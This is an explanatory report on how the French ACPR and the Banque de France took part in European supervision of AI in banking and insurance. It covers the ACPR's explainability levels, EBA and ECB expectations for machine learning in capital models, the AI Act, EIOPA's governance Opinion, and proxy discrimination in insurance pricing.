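# The ACPR and the Banque de France in European supervisory work on AI in finance

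## Where do the French authorities sit in European supervision, and what had they said about AI?

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) is the French supervisor of banks and insurers. It is part of the Banque de France, the country's central bank, and works within a European system that sets most of the rules it applies. Banks and insurers in that system use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide on loans, price policies and search payments for signs of money laundering. Most of this is machine learning, in which software estimates a model from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models often predict better than older ones, but they are harder to understand and therefore harder to check.

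Several European bodies have set out how they want banks and insurers to handle the problem, and the French authorities took part in that work. Their participation does not show how far they shaped it, because a country can sit on a committee, or share its view, without changing what the committee publishes.

### Who supervises whom

The governor of the Banque de France chairs the ACPR, and the ACPR's budget is an annex to the central bank's. The central bank also manages the ACPR's buildings, computing and personnel administration. The ACPR has its own board for supervisory decisions, made up of the governor, judges, academics and specialists in banking and insurance. According to its *Rapport annuel 2025*, the ACPR had an average of 1,046 full-time-equivalent staff that year, for 653 banking-sector firms and 628 insurers and reinsurers.

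Who supervises a French bank depends mainly on its size. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which consists of the ECB and the national authorities. These banks include the six big French groups, BNP Paribas, Société Générale, Crédit Agricole, BPCE, Crédit Mutuel and La Banque Postale. They need the ECB's permission to use a new internal model to calculate their required capital. ACPR staff do much of the work behind such decisions. They sit on the ECB's supervisory teams and carry out inspections for it. Of the 56 bank inspections that the ACPR planned for 2025, 41 were on the ECB's behalf. The ACPR supervises smaller banks itself, as well as insurers of every size, because insurance has no equivalent of the SSM.

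Two EU agencies write common rules and guidance for supervision: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banking, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) for insurance and pensions. The ECB and the national authorities, not the agencies, supervise banks and insurers day to day, and they apply what the agencies write.

In both agencies, a Board of Supervisors takes the main decisions. Each EU country has one voting member, the head of its national supervisor, and the ACPR fills the French seat. Under the agencies' founding regulations of 2010, most decisions, including opinions, need a simple majority with one vote per member. Guidelines and draft technical standards need a qualified majority of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EBA also requires a majority both among the countries inside the banking union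 and among those outside it. France, with about 15 per cent of the EU's population, therefore has more weight in votes on guidelines than in votes on opinions, where it has one vote in 27.

The SSM's Supervisory Board consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one member for each participating country. It normally decides by simple majority, and the chair breaks ties. Its decisions are formally drafts, which take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within a set period. The governor of the Banque de France is a member of that council, so the French authorities have a place at both stages.

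The ACPR reports taking part in meetings of the European supervisory agencies' governing bodies 23 times in 2025, and in 19 meetings of the ECB's Supervisory Board. It also belonged to 125 European committees and working groups, up from 105 the year before, and had 32 people seconded to European agencies and 85 to banking union bodies. Its priorities for 2026 include continuing its "stratégie d'influence" in Europe and beyond, although that item comes from the part of the ACPR that deals with failing banks and insurers.

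These numbers show presence and a fair amount of effort. They do not show how often AI was on the agenda, what the French member argued, how anyone voted, or whether a draft changed afterwards. Any other national supervisor with the same seats could report a similar number of board meetings. Good evidence that the ACPR changed a text would be a draft, a French proposal to amend it, and a later version that adopts the proposal.

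### What each kind of document can oblige anyone to do

The texts in this field differ a good deal in force. A discussion paper sets out ideas for comment and is not binding. A report by the EBA or EIOPA presents findings, sometimes with recommendations, and is not binding either. An opinion has more effect in practice, because the agency uses it to tell national supervisors how it thinks they should read or apply existing law. It creates no new legal duty for a firm, but supervisors may well raise its contents at the firm's next inspection.

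Guidelines are subject to a "comply or explain" procedure. Each national authority has two months to declare whether it complies or intends to, and must give reasons if it does not. An authority can also declare compliance with a reservation, as the ACPR did in a recent case outside AI. The ACPR says it contributed heavily to the EBA's guidelines on environmental, social and governance risks, which came out in early 2025. In June it declared that it complied, but said the guidelines could not oblige a bank to collect data that its business partners would no longer have to publish under EU reporting law.

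Among binding rules, an EU regulation applies directly, while a directive needs national law to carry it out. The EBA or EIOPA drafts technical standards, which become law when the European Commission adopts them. The distinction between binding and non-binding texts is less clear where a firm needs permission. A bank that must ask its supervisor to approve a model has good reason to read a non-binding paper on what supervisors would accept.

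### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a type of binding rule that was new to financial supervisors. It regulates AI systems somewhat like machines or toys. It bans a few practices, and it requires providers of "high-risk" systems to meet standards on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight before putting them on the market. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025), the first deputy governor of the Banque de France, contrasts this product-safety approach with financial regulation, which covers institutions and how they organise and run their business. Beau names two high-risk uses that mainly concern the sector: assessing the creditworthiness of individual loan applicants, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Business lending, fraud prevention, automated trading, and home and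 car insurance fall outside both categories, even where a faulty model could do serious damage. Financial law still applies to them, and the ACPR also expects to enforce the AI Act for the high-risk uses.

### The ACPR's first paper and the 2019 workshops

The ACPR had been working on AI for six years by the time the AI Act passed. The governor announced a task force at the Paris Fintech Forum in 2018 (ACPR, 2019). The task force brought banks, insurers, financial start-ups and trade associations together with the markets regulator, the data protection authority, the anti-money-laundering intelligence unit and the Treasury. Its discussions led to *Intelligence artificielle*, a paper by two members of the ACPR's innovation unit (Fliche and Yang, 2018), which surveyed current and possible uses of AI, along with the opportunities and risks. The ACPR (2018) invited comments on the paper from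 the firms it oversees and anyone else concerned.

Financial firms replied that they were eager for regulatory guidance, so in March 2019 the ACPR asked for volunteers to show its staff their models. It made clear that the exercise had no connection with its supervisory procedures. In the main workshops, data scientists from both sides went through the source code. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), the paper that followed, describes the exercise and gives a good idea of what French supervisors had seen by then.

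The first topic was money laundering and sanctions. One bank had software that compared payments with sanctions lists and raised alerts, which a first team of analysts checked before passing the difficult ones to a second. The bank trained a neural network to send the most sensitive alerts straight to the second team, and the first team's workload fell by about 10 per cent. But if the first team no longer sees certain alerts, it is hard to tell what the model gets wrong, so the bank had some first-level analysts go on labelling payments in parallel with the model. A second bank used machine learning to find suspicious transactions that its existing rules had missed. It doubled the share of alerts that ended in a report to the authorities, but decided against parallel labelling because it judged that any useful sample would be too large.

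The second topic was meant to be the internal models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital. The volunteers proposed something slightly different, so the ACPR studied credit models, whose scores can also feed into capital calculations. A banking group showed a model for household equipment loans that had to help produce a decision within five minutes. It used gradient tree boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The Gini score, which measures how well a model separates good borrowers from bad, rose by only a few percentage points, though some of the group's weaker models gained up to 23. A consulting firm was more cautious. It built complex models only to find out where a traditional regression went wrong, then turned what it learned into simple rules that it added to the regression. This is suggestive evidence at best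 for the capital question, because the banking group's lending models were not yet in production and neither workshop took a full capital model through approval.

In the third workshop, an insurer pre-filled home insurance quotes for people who already held another policy, such as car insurance. A model predicted whether the customer lived in a house or a flat, whether they owned it, and how many rooms it had. It was right about 90 per cent of the time, allowing for an error of one room. The insurer at first ticked cover for valuables on every quote. After 60 per cent of customers unticked it, the insurer used the model's prediction instead. An uncorrected mistake could leave a customer with a false declaration on the policy, so the insurer added a pop-up telling customers to check the details.

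Of these uses, only credit scoring for individuals would later count as high-risk under the AI Act.

### Four criteria and four levels of explanation

Dupont and colleagues drew four criteria from the workshops for judging an algorithm in finance.

- **Data management** covers the data a model learns from and what the firm does to it before and after training, including any step to remove unfair bias.
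- **Performance** is partly a matter of prediction and partly of business results. The choice of measure can itself cause trouble: an insurer that trains a sales model to maximise revenue may build in the conflict of interest that the law on selling insurance exists to prevent.
- **Stability** means that the model goes on working as time passes. Customers change, new data never quite resemble the training data, and retraining can give the same applicant a different answer. For this last problem the authors recommend keeping every version that the firm has used.
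- **Explainability** is the degree to which a model's behaviour, or a single result, can be made understandable to a given audience.

According to the paper, a firm cannot maximise all four at once. A more accurate model may be harder to explain, so the firm has to decide how much explanation it needs before choosing a technique.

They propose a four-level scale to help with that choice. To see how it works, suppose a woman asks her bank for €4,000 to buy a kitchen, and a model like the one in the credit workshop scores her below the threshold.

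At level 1, *observation*, the bank tells her what the system is for and what its inputs and outputs are. She learns that a scoring model trained on past loans used her application, her credit history and her use of her account, and that her score was too low, but not why it was too low.

At level 2, *justification*, the bank gives the reason. Her two late payments last year and the size of the loan compared with her income counted against her. The bank might add a counterfactual, meaning a change that would have reversed the result. For example, it would have approved a request for €2,500.

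Level 3, *approximation*, concerns how the model works, and its audience is more likely to be the bank's control staff or an auditor. They study the model's structure and run an explanatory method on it, such as SHAP, which divides a score into the contributions of each input. They may find that late payments dominate and that the loan amount matters only above a certain share of income. These findings are useful, but they reduce a very large number of branches to a few general patterns.

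Level 4, *replication*, is meant to prove that the algorithm works correctly. The auditor reads the source code line by line, analyses all the data and examines the model's parameters. The auditor should then be able to reproduce the refusal. The banking group in the workshop already did part of this, as its internal validation team re-ran the code that generates each model.

The levels describe explanations, not models. A simple decision tree can receive a level-4 explanation that lists every branch, or a level-1 explanation that merely says it is a decision tree. Which level a firm needs depends on who is asking and on what could go wrong. Dupont and colleagues suggested the following:

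| Use | Customer or daily user | Internal control | Auditor or validation team | Governing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation offer on an insurance claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Pre-filled insurance quote | 2 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Alerts for freezing assets | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Calculation of solvency margins | – | – | 4 | 2 |

The analyst who handles asset-freezing alerts needs only a level 1 explanation because she checks each name against the list herself, whatever triggered the alert. The table unfortunately omits loans to individuals, which later became central. A refused loan applicant would presumably get a level 2 explanation, by analogy with the insurance quote. The paper acknowledges that a single scale oversimplifies the quality of an explanation, and it asked respondents whether four was the right number of levels.

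### An audit in two parts

The same paper describes how an internal auditor or a supervisor might examine such a system. In the analytical part, the auditor studies the documentation, source code, model and data. This suits high-stakes algorithms, those for which the firm has set level 3 or 4. If the firm has chosen level 1 or 2, the auditor should first ask whether that level is too low for the risks.

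The other part is empirical. The auditor treats the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. Explanatory methods help here too, and the paper adds two further tests. The auditor can run the firm's model on a *benchmark dataset* of the auditor's own test cases, real or synthetic, perhaps to see how it treats a particular group of applicants. The auditor can also build a *challenger model* and examine where its outputs differ from those of the firm's model.

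According to the paper, building a credit model for a bank typically takes tens of people several years, and ACPR inspections at the time checked the bank's existing model and did not build alternatives. Every firm also stores its data in its own format, so a supervisor would have to adapt its challenger model for each one. This part of the paper is best read as a plan for what a supervisor might one day be able to do.

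Banks already recalibrate traditional capital models as new data arrive, and must report material changes to the supervisor. The paper found no reason to treat updates to machine-learning models differently. It left open the larger question of the conditions on which banks and insurers might use machine learning in capital models at all, and invited comments on it. Comments closed on 11 September 2020, according to France FinTech's *ACPR consultation*, a notice from a trade association. None of this became a rule, and five years later Beau still described the two papers as avenues for consideration and wrote that the ACPR would need to develop a comprehensive policy gradually.

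### What others had already written

The ACPR was among the early authorities to publish on AI, but it was not the first. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published its study *Big Data Meets Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018, six months before the first French paper. BaFin expected firms to be able to explain AI-based decisions to outside experts, and was critical of pure black boxes. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines with seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, published principles for AI in finance in July 2019, under the headings of soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. The EBA's report on big data and advanced analytics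 appeared in January 2020, five months before the second French paper.

Dupont and colleagues also drew on European work. They reproduce the expert group's seven requirements and refer to EBA and EIOPA guidelines in their advice on outsourcing.

A call for good data, robust models and understandable results in a later European text would be weak evidence of French influence, since nearly everyone was asking for them by mid-2020. Challenger models would also be weak evidence, because the consulting firm in the ACPR's own workshop was already building them. The four-level scale and the paper's way of assigning a level to each audience and risk are more distinctive. If a European text used that scale, or its terms observation, justification, approximation and replication, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

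## Can a bank use machine learning to set its capital requirement?

A bank can use machine learning to set its capital requirement if its supervisor approves the model. EU law does not rule out any particular technique, but the bank has to understand and justify its model, and complex machine learning makes that harder. The ACPR's 2020 paper did not settle the conditions under which supervisors should accept such models. The EBA proposed conditions in 2021 and largely confirmed them in 2023, and the ECB published its own expectations for large banks in 2025.

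### How a capital model works

A bank has to finance part of its lending with its own capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. For credit risk, it can calculate the required amount from standard percentages in the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), the main EU law on the subject, or from its own model under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. According to a press release by the ECB (2025), the large banks under its direct supervision used their own models for about 60 per cent of their risk-weighted credit exposures in June 2024.

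The central estimate in an IRB model is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The bank estimates it in two steps. It first ranks borrowers by risk and sorts them into grades (*risk differentiation*). It then gives every borrower in a grade the same PD, the average of the grade's yearly default rates over a long period (*risk quantification*).

The following example is invented. A bank has sorted its home loans into three grades and has five years of data on defaults.

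| Grade | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Long-run PD | Capital for a €100,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% | €1,400 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | €3,100 |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 7.0% | €6,200 |

The last column uses the CRR's formula for home loans and assumes that the bank loses 20 per cent of the loan when a borrower defaults. The formula estimates the share of borrowers in a grade who would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. For grade 2, the result is about 17.6 per cent. Subtracting the 2 per cent who default in an average year leaves 15.6 per cent. Multiplying that by the 20 per cent loss gives 3.1 per cent of the loan, or €3,100.

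A better ranking model changes which borrowers are in each grade, but not this formula. Moving a borrower from grade 2 to grade 3 doubles the capital the bank needs for the loan.

### Where machine learning comes in

The EBA's January 2020 report on big data covered banking in general. It listed four things a bank needs (data management, technical infrastructure, governance and a sound method of analysis) and a longer set of conditions for trust, such as explainability, fairness and data protection. The EBA (2021) turned to capital models in its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models*, published that November. In that paper, "machine learning" means only models with many parameters, which need a lot of data and can capture non-linear relationships. This definition excludes ordinary regressions, which most banks use for their capital models, although whether the AI Act covers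 them was later disputed.

The EBA observed that IRB models had changed little in 15 to 20 years. Banks already used machine learning to decide on loans, but surveys by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, showed them moving away from it for regulatory purposes. One of the main obstacles banks named was that supervisors did not understand such models and might not approve them. The EBA thought it could help by stating what supervisors expected.

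Banks that used machine learning for IRB purposes mostly used it to support a traditional model. It helped them clean data or search a large set of variables for those that predict default. A bank could also have software read text about a company and move it up or down a grade. Some banks built machine learning challenger models to test the official one. The EBA thought that machine learning might also do all of the ranking of borrowers, if the bank could meet the legal requirements.

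Machine learning is less useful in the second step, which is largely taking averages. The CRR requires at least five years of data from at least one source, and newer kinds of data often do not go back that far. Suppose a bank has two years of detailed current-account data. It can use them to train a model to rank borrowers, but it cannot tell which grades borrowers would have been in during the last recession, so it has no long-run default rate for the new grades.

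### The EBA's recommendations

In 2021, the EBA proposed principles rather than a list of acceptable models. Its follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), repeated them with few changes in an annex.

The staff who develop and validate a model need enough skill to judge whether its variables make economic sense. Senior managers need a simpler document that at least names the main variables. A loan officer who overrides a grade needs to know what the model has already taken into account. Otherwise she might lower a company's grade for losing its largest customer when the model has already lowered it for the resulting fall in sales.

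The EBA also recommends that banks avoid complexity unless it significantly improves prediction, leave out variables that add little, and prefer conventional data to text or images if the results are similar. It gives no figure for a significant improvement, so a bank that gained only a few Gini points, like the banking group in the ACPR's credit workshop, would have to argue that the gain was significant.

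The main statistical concern is *overfitting*, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. The EBA's discussion paper gives the example of a decision tree. A tree with two levels of questions can make up to four predictions, using up to three variables. A tree with ten levels can make up to 1,024 predictions, using up to 1,023 variables, and some of its branches may describe only a handful of past borrowers. The number of levels is a *hyperparameter*, a setting fixed before training. The EBA recommends that validation staff check the reasons for such settings and test the model on borrowers and periods that were not in its training data.

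To explain a model, the bank should examine how each variable affects the result when the others stay the same, and how much each one contributes overall. It should then check whether the relationships make economic sense, and summarise them in plain terms for everyone who uses the model.

A machine-learning model may react strongly to current conditions and move many borrowers into worse grades at once, which would quickly raise the bank's capital requirement. The EBA therefore recommends checking how stable the model's grade assignments are.

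### When a retrained model counts as a changed one

A bank needs permission for any material change to an IRB model, which is a problem if the model retrains itself every week. The EBA pointed out in 2021 that credit risk does not usually change quickly, so updates should be rare. It also advised banks to compare each new version with the last one approved, in case many small changes added up to a large one.

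The industry asked for more detail, and in 2023 the EBA tied its advice to an existing regulation on model changes. A change is material if it significantly alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across grades, and a bank may not split a material change into smaller ones. If retraining moved a fifth of the grade 2 borrowers in the example into grade 3, the bank would probably have to ask for permission. The bank can retrain a challenger model as often as it likes, as long as the official model stays the same.

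This makes a capital model that learns continuously much less appealing. A bank can still use machine learning to build a model, then freeze it and submit it for approval.

### What the banks replied

The discussion paper contained 17 questions and received 14 responses, three of them confidential. Eight came from associations and six from individual banks and advisory firms in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands. In a press release, the EBA (2023) reported broad support for its recommendations, but the follow-up report warns that the replies reflect brief experience or plans for the future. It also notes that supervisors in several countries believed banks were using machine learning to value property more often than the replies suggested.

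In its *Response to the EBA Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (February 2022), the French Banking Federation (FBF), which represents more than 390 banks, said that its members generally did not use sophisticated machine learning in IRB models. They found it hard to interpret and put into practice, and doubted that the regulator would accept it. One member was considering a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which borrowers in default would recover, because simpler methods had performed poorly.

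In a later answer in the same reply, however, the FBF describes members using machine learning to select variables, rank risks and build challenger models. These models most likely supported or checked the official ones, but the FBF does not say so explicitly. It also warns that the coming revision of the CRR would limit what banks could gain from better models.

The FBF also found it unclear how the EBA's initiative fitted with the ACPR's initiatives and the Commission's proposed AI Act. The EBA's 2023 report discussed the AI Act at length but did not mention the ACPR's work, so it answered only part of the French banks' question.

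On explainability, the EBA reported the following figures:

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 40% |
| Better reporting and documentation | 28% |
| Graphical tools | 20% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 8% |

The EBA describes the 40 per cent as a share of respondents and gives their number as 14, but 40 per cent of 14 is 5.6. The figures would fit a total of 25 mentions if some respondents named several methods. The EBA does not explain what the percentages are based on, so they are best read as a rough order of popularity.

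Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members, and here they divide a prediction among the variables. Suppose a model predicts a 2 per cent chance of default for the average borrower and 7 per cent for a man with late payments and high debts. Taking his late payments first raises the prediction from 2 to 4 per cent, and adding his debts raises it to 7, so late payments account for two points and debts for three. Taking his debts first raises the prediction from 2 to 3 per cent, and adding his late payments raises it to 7, so debts account for one point and late payments for four. The Shapley values are the averages over both orders, which are three points for late payments and two for debts.

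The result explains the model's prediction, not why people default. The EBA cautions that each explanation method gives only a partial understanding of a model and that choosing one can be difficult.

### Are capital models high-risk under the AI Act?

An IRB model for home loans estimates whether individuals will repay, so it could seem to fall into the AI Act's high-risk category for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the EBA asked for it to clarify that the category covered only systems used in granting loans. The EBA argued that the Act was meant to protect people's access to credit, and that calculating a bank's capital does not decide whether anyone gets a loan.

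The final Act largely grants this in recital 58, under which AI systems provided for by EU law to calculate capital requirements should not count as high-risk. The Commission took the same position in its 2026 draft guidelines, which exclude models used only for prudential purposes. Recitals and guidelines help to interpret the Act but cannot create or change its rules.

The word "only" matters because of the CRR's *use test*. A bank's ratings must play an essential role in its risk management and credit approval, so that it does not use one model to lower its capital requirement and another to run its business. The model that ranks borrowers for capital purposes may therefore also help to decide who gets a loan, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. If the bank then drops a variable to comply with the Act's rules on bias, the ranking changes, and the capital requirement may change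 too.

In a preliminary comparison, the EBA concluded that most of the Act's requirements would cause little trouble here because they resemble existing banking rules or concern paperwork. The exceptions were bias testing and human oversight. The EBA argued that a well-run model that separates borrowers by credit risk would not, in itself, violate fundamental rights. This part of its case is less convincing, because a model can predict defaults accurately and still disadvantage an ethnic group through a variable such as postcode. The EBA acknowledges that the capital rules do not aim to prevent discrimination, but it does expect banks to investigate non-financial variables that predict default and to consider whether financial ones would work as well.

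### What the ECB expects of large banks

For the largest banks, including the six big French groups, the ECB's guide to internal models is now the more important text. The ECB added a section on machine learning in July 2025 (ECB, 2025). In questions and answers published with the guide, it said it was responding to industry requests for clarity and had consulted banks at online roundtables in late 2024 instead of holding a public consultation (ECB, 2025). The current version dates from June 2026, and its only listed change was the removal of material on an unrelated estimate (ECB, 2026).

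The ECB (2026) stresses in a press release that its guides are not binding, though these banks still need its permission to use a model. The guide defines machine learning much as the EBA does and excludes linear and logistic regression. The ECB generally treats a switch from a mostly traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as a material change, so the bank must apply for approval.

On several points the guide goes into more detail than the EBA's recommendations:

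- **Self-updating models.** The bank must justify using one, monitor it, and prevent it from putting material changes into effect automatically. It should also notice when a series of small changes has become a material one.
- **Explanations.** The bank should be able to show how each variable affects the model as a whole, and how the main ones contributed to a particular prediction. Validation staff should review the explanatory tools themselves at least once a year.
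- **Records.** Someone else should be able to rebuild the model. This can require the bank to store the starting values of its random number generators and even the order of the training data.
- **Internal audit.** For very complex or self-updating models, the yearly audit plan should normally include an in-depth review.

The guide also describes how overfitting can distort capital requirements. Banks often use the same past borrowers to train the ranking model and to calculate each grade's PD. A complex model may have partly memorised which of them defaulted, and so placed almost all of the defaulters in grade 3. Grade 1 then looks safer than it will be for new borrowers. In the invented example, its recorded default rate might be 0.2 per cent when the true rate is 0.6 per cent, and the bank would hold too little capital against grade 1 loans. The ECB expects banks to assess and address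 this bias.

### How close are these texts to the ACPR's paper?

The four criteria that Dupont and colleagues proposed in 2020 all have counterparts in the later texts.

| ACPR criterion | EBA recommendations | ECB guide |
|---|---|---|
| Data management, including removal of unfair bias | Good data that resemble the bank's own borrowers | Extra analysis of data formats, missing values and sources of bias |
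| Performance, in prediction and in business terms | Complexity only for a significant gain in prediction | Complexity weighed against prediction and the bank's aims |
| Stability over time and after retraining | Steady grades and infrequent updates | Monitoring of performance and automatic changes |
| Explainability, on four levels | Effect and weight of each variable, with a plain summary | Depth of explanation set for each audience |

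The ACPR and the EBA treat bias differently, which the first row does not show. The ACPR paper addressed unfair treatment of customers as well as statistical error. The EBA gives overfitting as its example when it recommends that banks detect bias in a capital model, and it discusses discrimination mainly in connection with the AI Act.

Like the ACPR paper, the EBA concluded that the existing rules on model changes should apply to retraining. Both were working from EU rules that already bound banks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the paper influenced the EBA.

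The ECB's guide most closely resembles the ACPR's work in its advice to give different audiences different depths of explanation, which is also the idea behind the ACPR's scale. But the ECB bases this advice on articles of the CRR and does not use the ACPR's four levels. The idea was also already circulating among banks. In 2022 the FBF said its members gave overall explanations to the people responsible for a model and individual explanations to those who used it. The guide also calls for documentation that allows replication, and the ACPR's fourth level is called "replication", but the CRR already required banks to let third parties replicate their grades.

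Neither of the EBA's two papers names its authors or cites the ACPR's work, and the 2023 report identifies French respondents only by country. The ECB says experts from national authorities helped revise its guide, but does not name the experts or their authorities. ACPR staff may well have been among them. The EBA's clearest revision between 2021 and 2023 was on model changes. It followed comments from the industry, though the FBF's reply had not asked for it.

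## What does EIOPA expect of insurers that use AI?

EIOPA expects an insurer to work out how much harm each of its AI systems could do, to customers or to the insurer itself, and to control the system accordingly. It set this out in August 2025 in an Opinion that builds on principles a group of experts had written four years earlier. EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors, including the ACPR in France. EIOPA wants insurers to check that their systems treat customers fairly, but largely lets insurers choose how to measure fairness. In July 2026, three members of the ACPR's staff published a paper on how to make that choice.

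### The 2021 principles

In September 2019 EIOPA set up a Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics, after a review of motor and health insurance found a strong trend towards data-driven business. The group published its report in June 2021. In its announcement, EIOPA (2021) described the report's guidance as non-binding and illustrative, and welcomed the findings as a starting point, although its own board had not written them.

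The actuarial consultancy Milliman lists six principles in *Artificial intelligence governance principles*. The first is proportionality, which the news site ActuIA reported as meaning that an insurer should assess the impact of each use of AI before deciding what controls it needs. The insurer should also look for bias and reduce it (fairness and non-discrimination), give explanations that suit the people receiving them (transparency and explainability), and have staff with clear responsibilities oversee its AI (human oversight). The last two principles call for sound data with proper records, and for systems that perform reliably and withstand attack.

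The group's members came from insurers, non-governmental organisations, trade unions and universities. BETTER FINANCE (2021), a European federation of investors' associations, contributed to the work. According to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence governance principles*, Pedro Écija Serrano of the accounting firm Grant Thornton chaired the governance workstream. EIOPA's announcement names no members, so it does not show whether a French supervisor, insurer or academic took part.

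### How the Opinion works

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains to supervisors how to interpret existing insurance law when an insurer or broker uses AI. It relies mainly on the Solvency II Directive, which governs how insurers manage their business and capital; the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how they design and sell products; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals with computer systems. The Opinion covers only AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, such as those that price car and home insurance.

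Suppose an insurer wants to price car insurance for 400,000 drivers with gradient tree boosting, the technique from the ACPR's credit workshop. The model will use each driver's age, driving record, car, mileage and postcode.

The insurer should first assess the impact of this use. EIOPA's criteria include the number of customers affected, how sensitive the data are, how far the system acts on its own, and how much money depends on it. The insurer should also consider whether the insurance is legally compulsory, as car insurance is. The pricing model needs strict controls on nearly all of these criteria, while a program that sorts the insurer's internal post would need very few.

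The insurer then chooses measures to match. EIOPA groups them under six headings, and for this model they would involve roughly the following:

- **Fairness and ethics.** The insurer trains its staff, makes reasonable efforts to remove bias from the data, and monitors premiums with fairness metrics. Customers need a way to complain, but the existing complaints procedure will normally do.
- **Data governance.** The data should be complete, accurate and appropriate. If the insurer has few past customers under 25, it should document the gap and deal with it. Data bought from another company have to meet the same standard.
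- **Records.** Someone should be able to reproduce the model. In an annex of examples, EIOPA suggests recording why the insurer chose this algorithm and, for high-impact uses, keeping the training data and the random seeds.
- **Explainability.** Supervisors and auditors should receive a full account of how the model works. A driver who asks should learn in plain language how it affected her premium.
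- **Human oversight.** The board answers for the use of AI. The compliance, audit and actuarial functions check the parts that fall to them, as does the data protection officer. The insurer may also appoint an AI officer or a committee.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The insurer tracks the model's errors, watches for changes in the data, protects it from tampering and keeps a fall-back plan.

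EIOPA allows some trade-offs between these measures. If an insurer cannot fully explain a system that reads photographs of damaged cars, and has no suitable alternative, it can compensate with closer human oversight. The car insurer would find it harder to justify this, because traditional pricing models are an alternative. EIOPA suggests that an insurer can use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, much as the consulting firm did in the ACPR's workshop.

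The insurer would still be responsible for the model if it bought it from a software company. If the supplier refused to disclose how the model worked, the insurer would have to rely on contract terms, outside audits or its own tests. Some simpler models, such as certain regressions, may not count as AI systems, but EIOPA points out that insurance law requires proportionate controls on mathematical models in any case.

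EIOPA's Opinion refers to the OECD, the G20, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors and EIOPA's own expert group, but it does not cite the ACPR or use its four levels of explanation. The annex takes its examples of impact indicators, records and fairness metrics directly from the expert group's 2021 report. The ACPR has a seat on the board that adopted the Opinion, but the text does not attribute any passage to a national authority.

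### What the insurers objected to

EIOPA consulted on a draft from February to May 2025, and the legal basis hardly changed afterwards. In the draft, EIOPA (2025) relied on four articles of DORA. The final text adds a fifth, Article 12 on backup and recovery, and cites the same articles from the other laws as the draft did.

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, feared that the draft would apply the AI Act's risk management system for high-risk AI to every AI system an insurer used, or at least to every one covered by the three insurance and IT laws. It thought either outcome would impose significant costs and contradict the Act's risk-based approach.

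In the final text, EIOPA states that the Opinion sets no new requirements and does not extend the AI Act's high-risk rules to all AI in insurance. It adds that it would expect very little for systems with little impact. However, EIOPA reads the Insurance Distribution Directive's requirement to act "honestly, fairly and professionally" as a reason to monitor AI with fairness metrics. In practice, an insurer that has never calculated such a metric has new work to do, even if the law has not changed.

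In its response to the draft Opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) asked whether "proportionate" controls should depend on the size of the insurer or on the effect of its software. It gave the example of a small insurer whose claims software could seriously affect its policyholders' lives. The final Opinion bases proportionality mostly on effect, since it ties the assessment to the system's potential impact on customers and on the insurer.

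Beau drew a broader conclusion from EIOPA's work, writing in November 2025 that insurance law imposes duties "almost equivalent" to those in the AI Act. He noted two minor differences: the administrative obligations are not the same, and under insurance law how strict the duties are depends on the system's risk. On this reading, the ACPR could examine a car insurance model and a life insurance model in much the same way. But the equivalence depends on EIOPA's interpretation of broad provisions, and its Opinion is not binding. In August 2027, two years after publishing the Opinion, EIOPA plans to review what national supervisors have done.

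### Why removing gender is not enough

Insurers have the least guidance on fairness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Test-Achats* case in 2011 that insurers may not charge men and women different prices, even if statistics show a difference in risk. The ban took effect in December 2012. An insurer can comply by leaving gender out of its pricing model, but other variables may carry much of the same information.

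The ACPR presented an example, which it credits to Charpentier (2024), at a meeting with the industry on 1 July 2026. Its slides, *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), show motor claim frequencies of 8.94 per cent for men and 8.20 per cent for women. A logistic regression that predicts claims without using gender still gives markedly different predictions for men and women when it uses only two other variables, and it almost reconstructs gender when it uses about ten.

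This probably does not mean that the model can identify each driver's gender, since it could reproduce the difference between the two averages while being wrong about many individuals. Logistic regression is an old and simple technique, so the problem does not depend on complex AI, although more data and more flexible models make it worse.

Suppose the average claim costs €2,000 and half the drivers are women. Men then cost the insurer an average of €178.80 a year and women €164. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the premium before expenses is €171.40. If it removes gender but uses ten variables that together stand in for it, men will still pay about €179 on average and women about €164.

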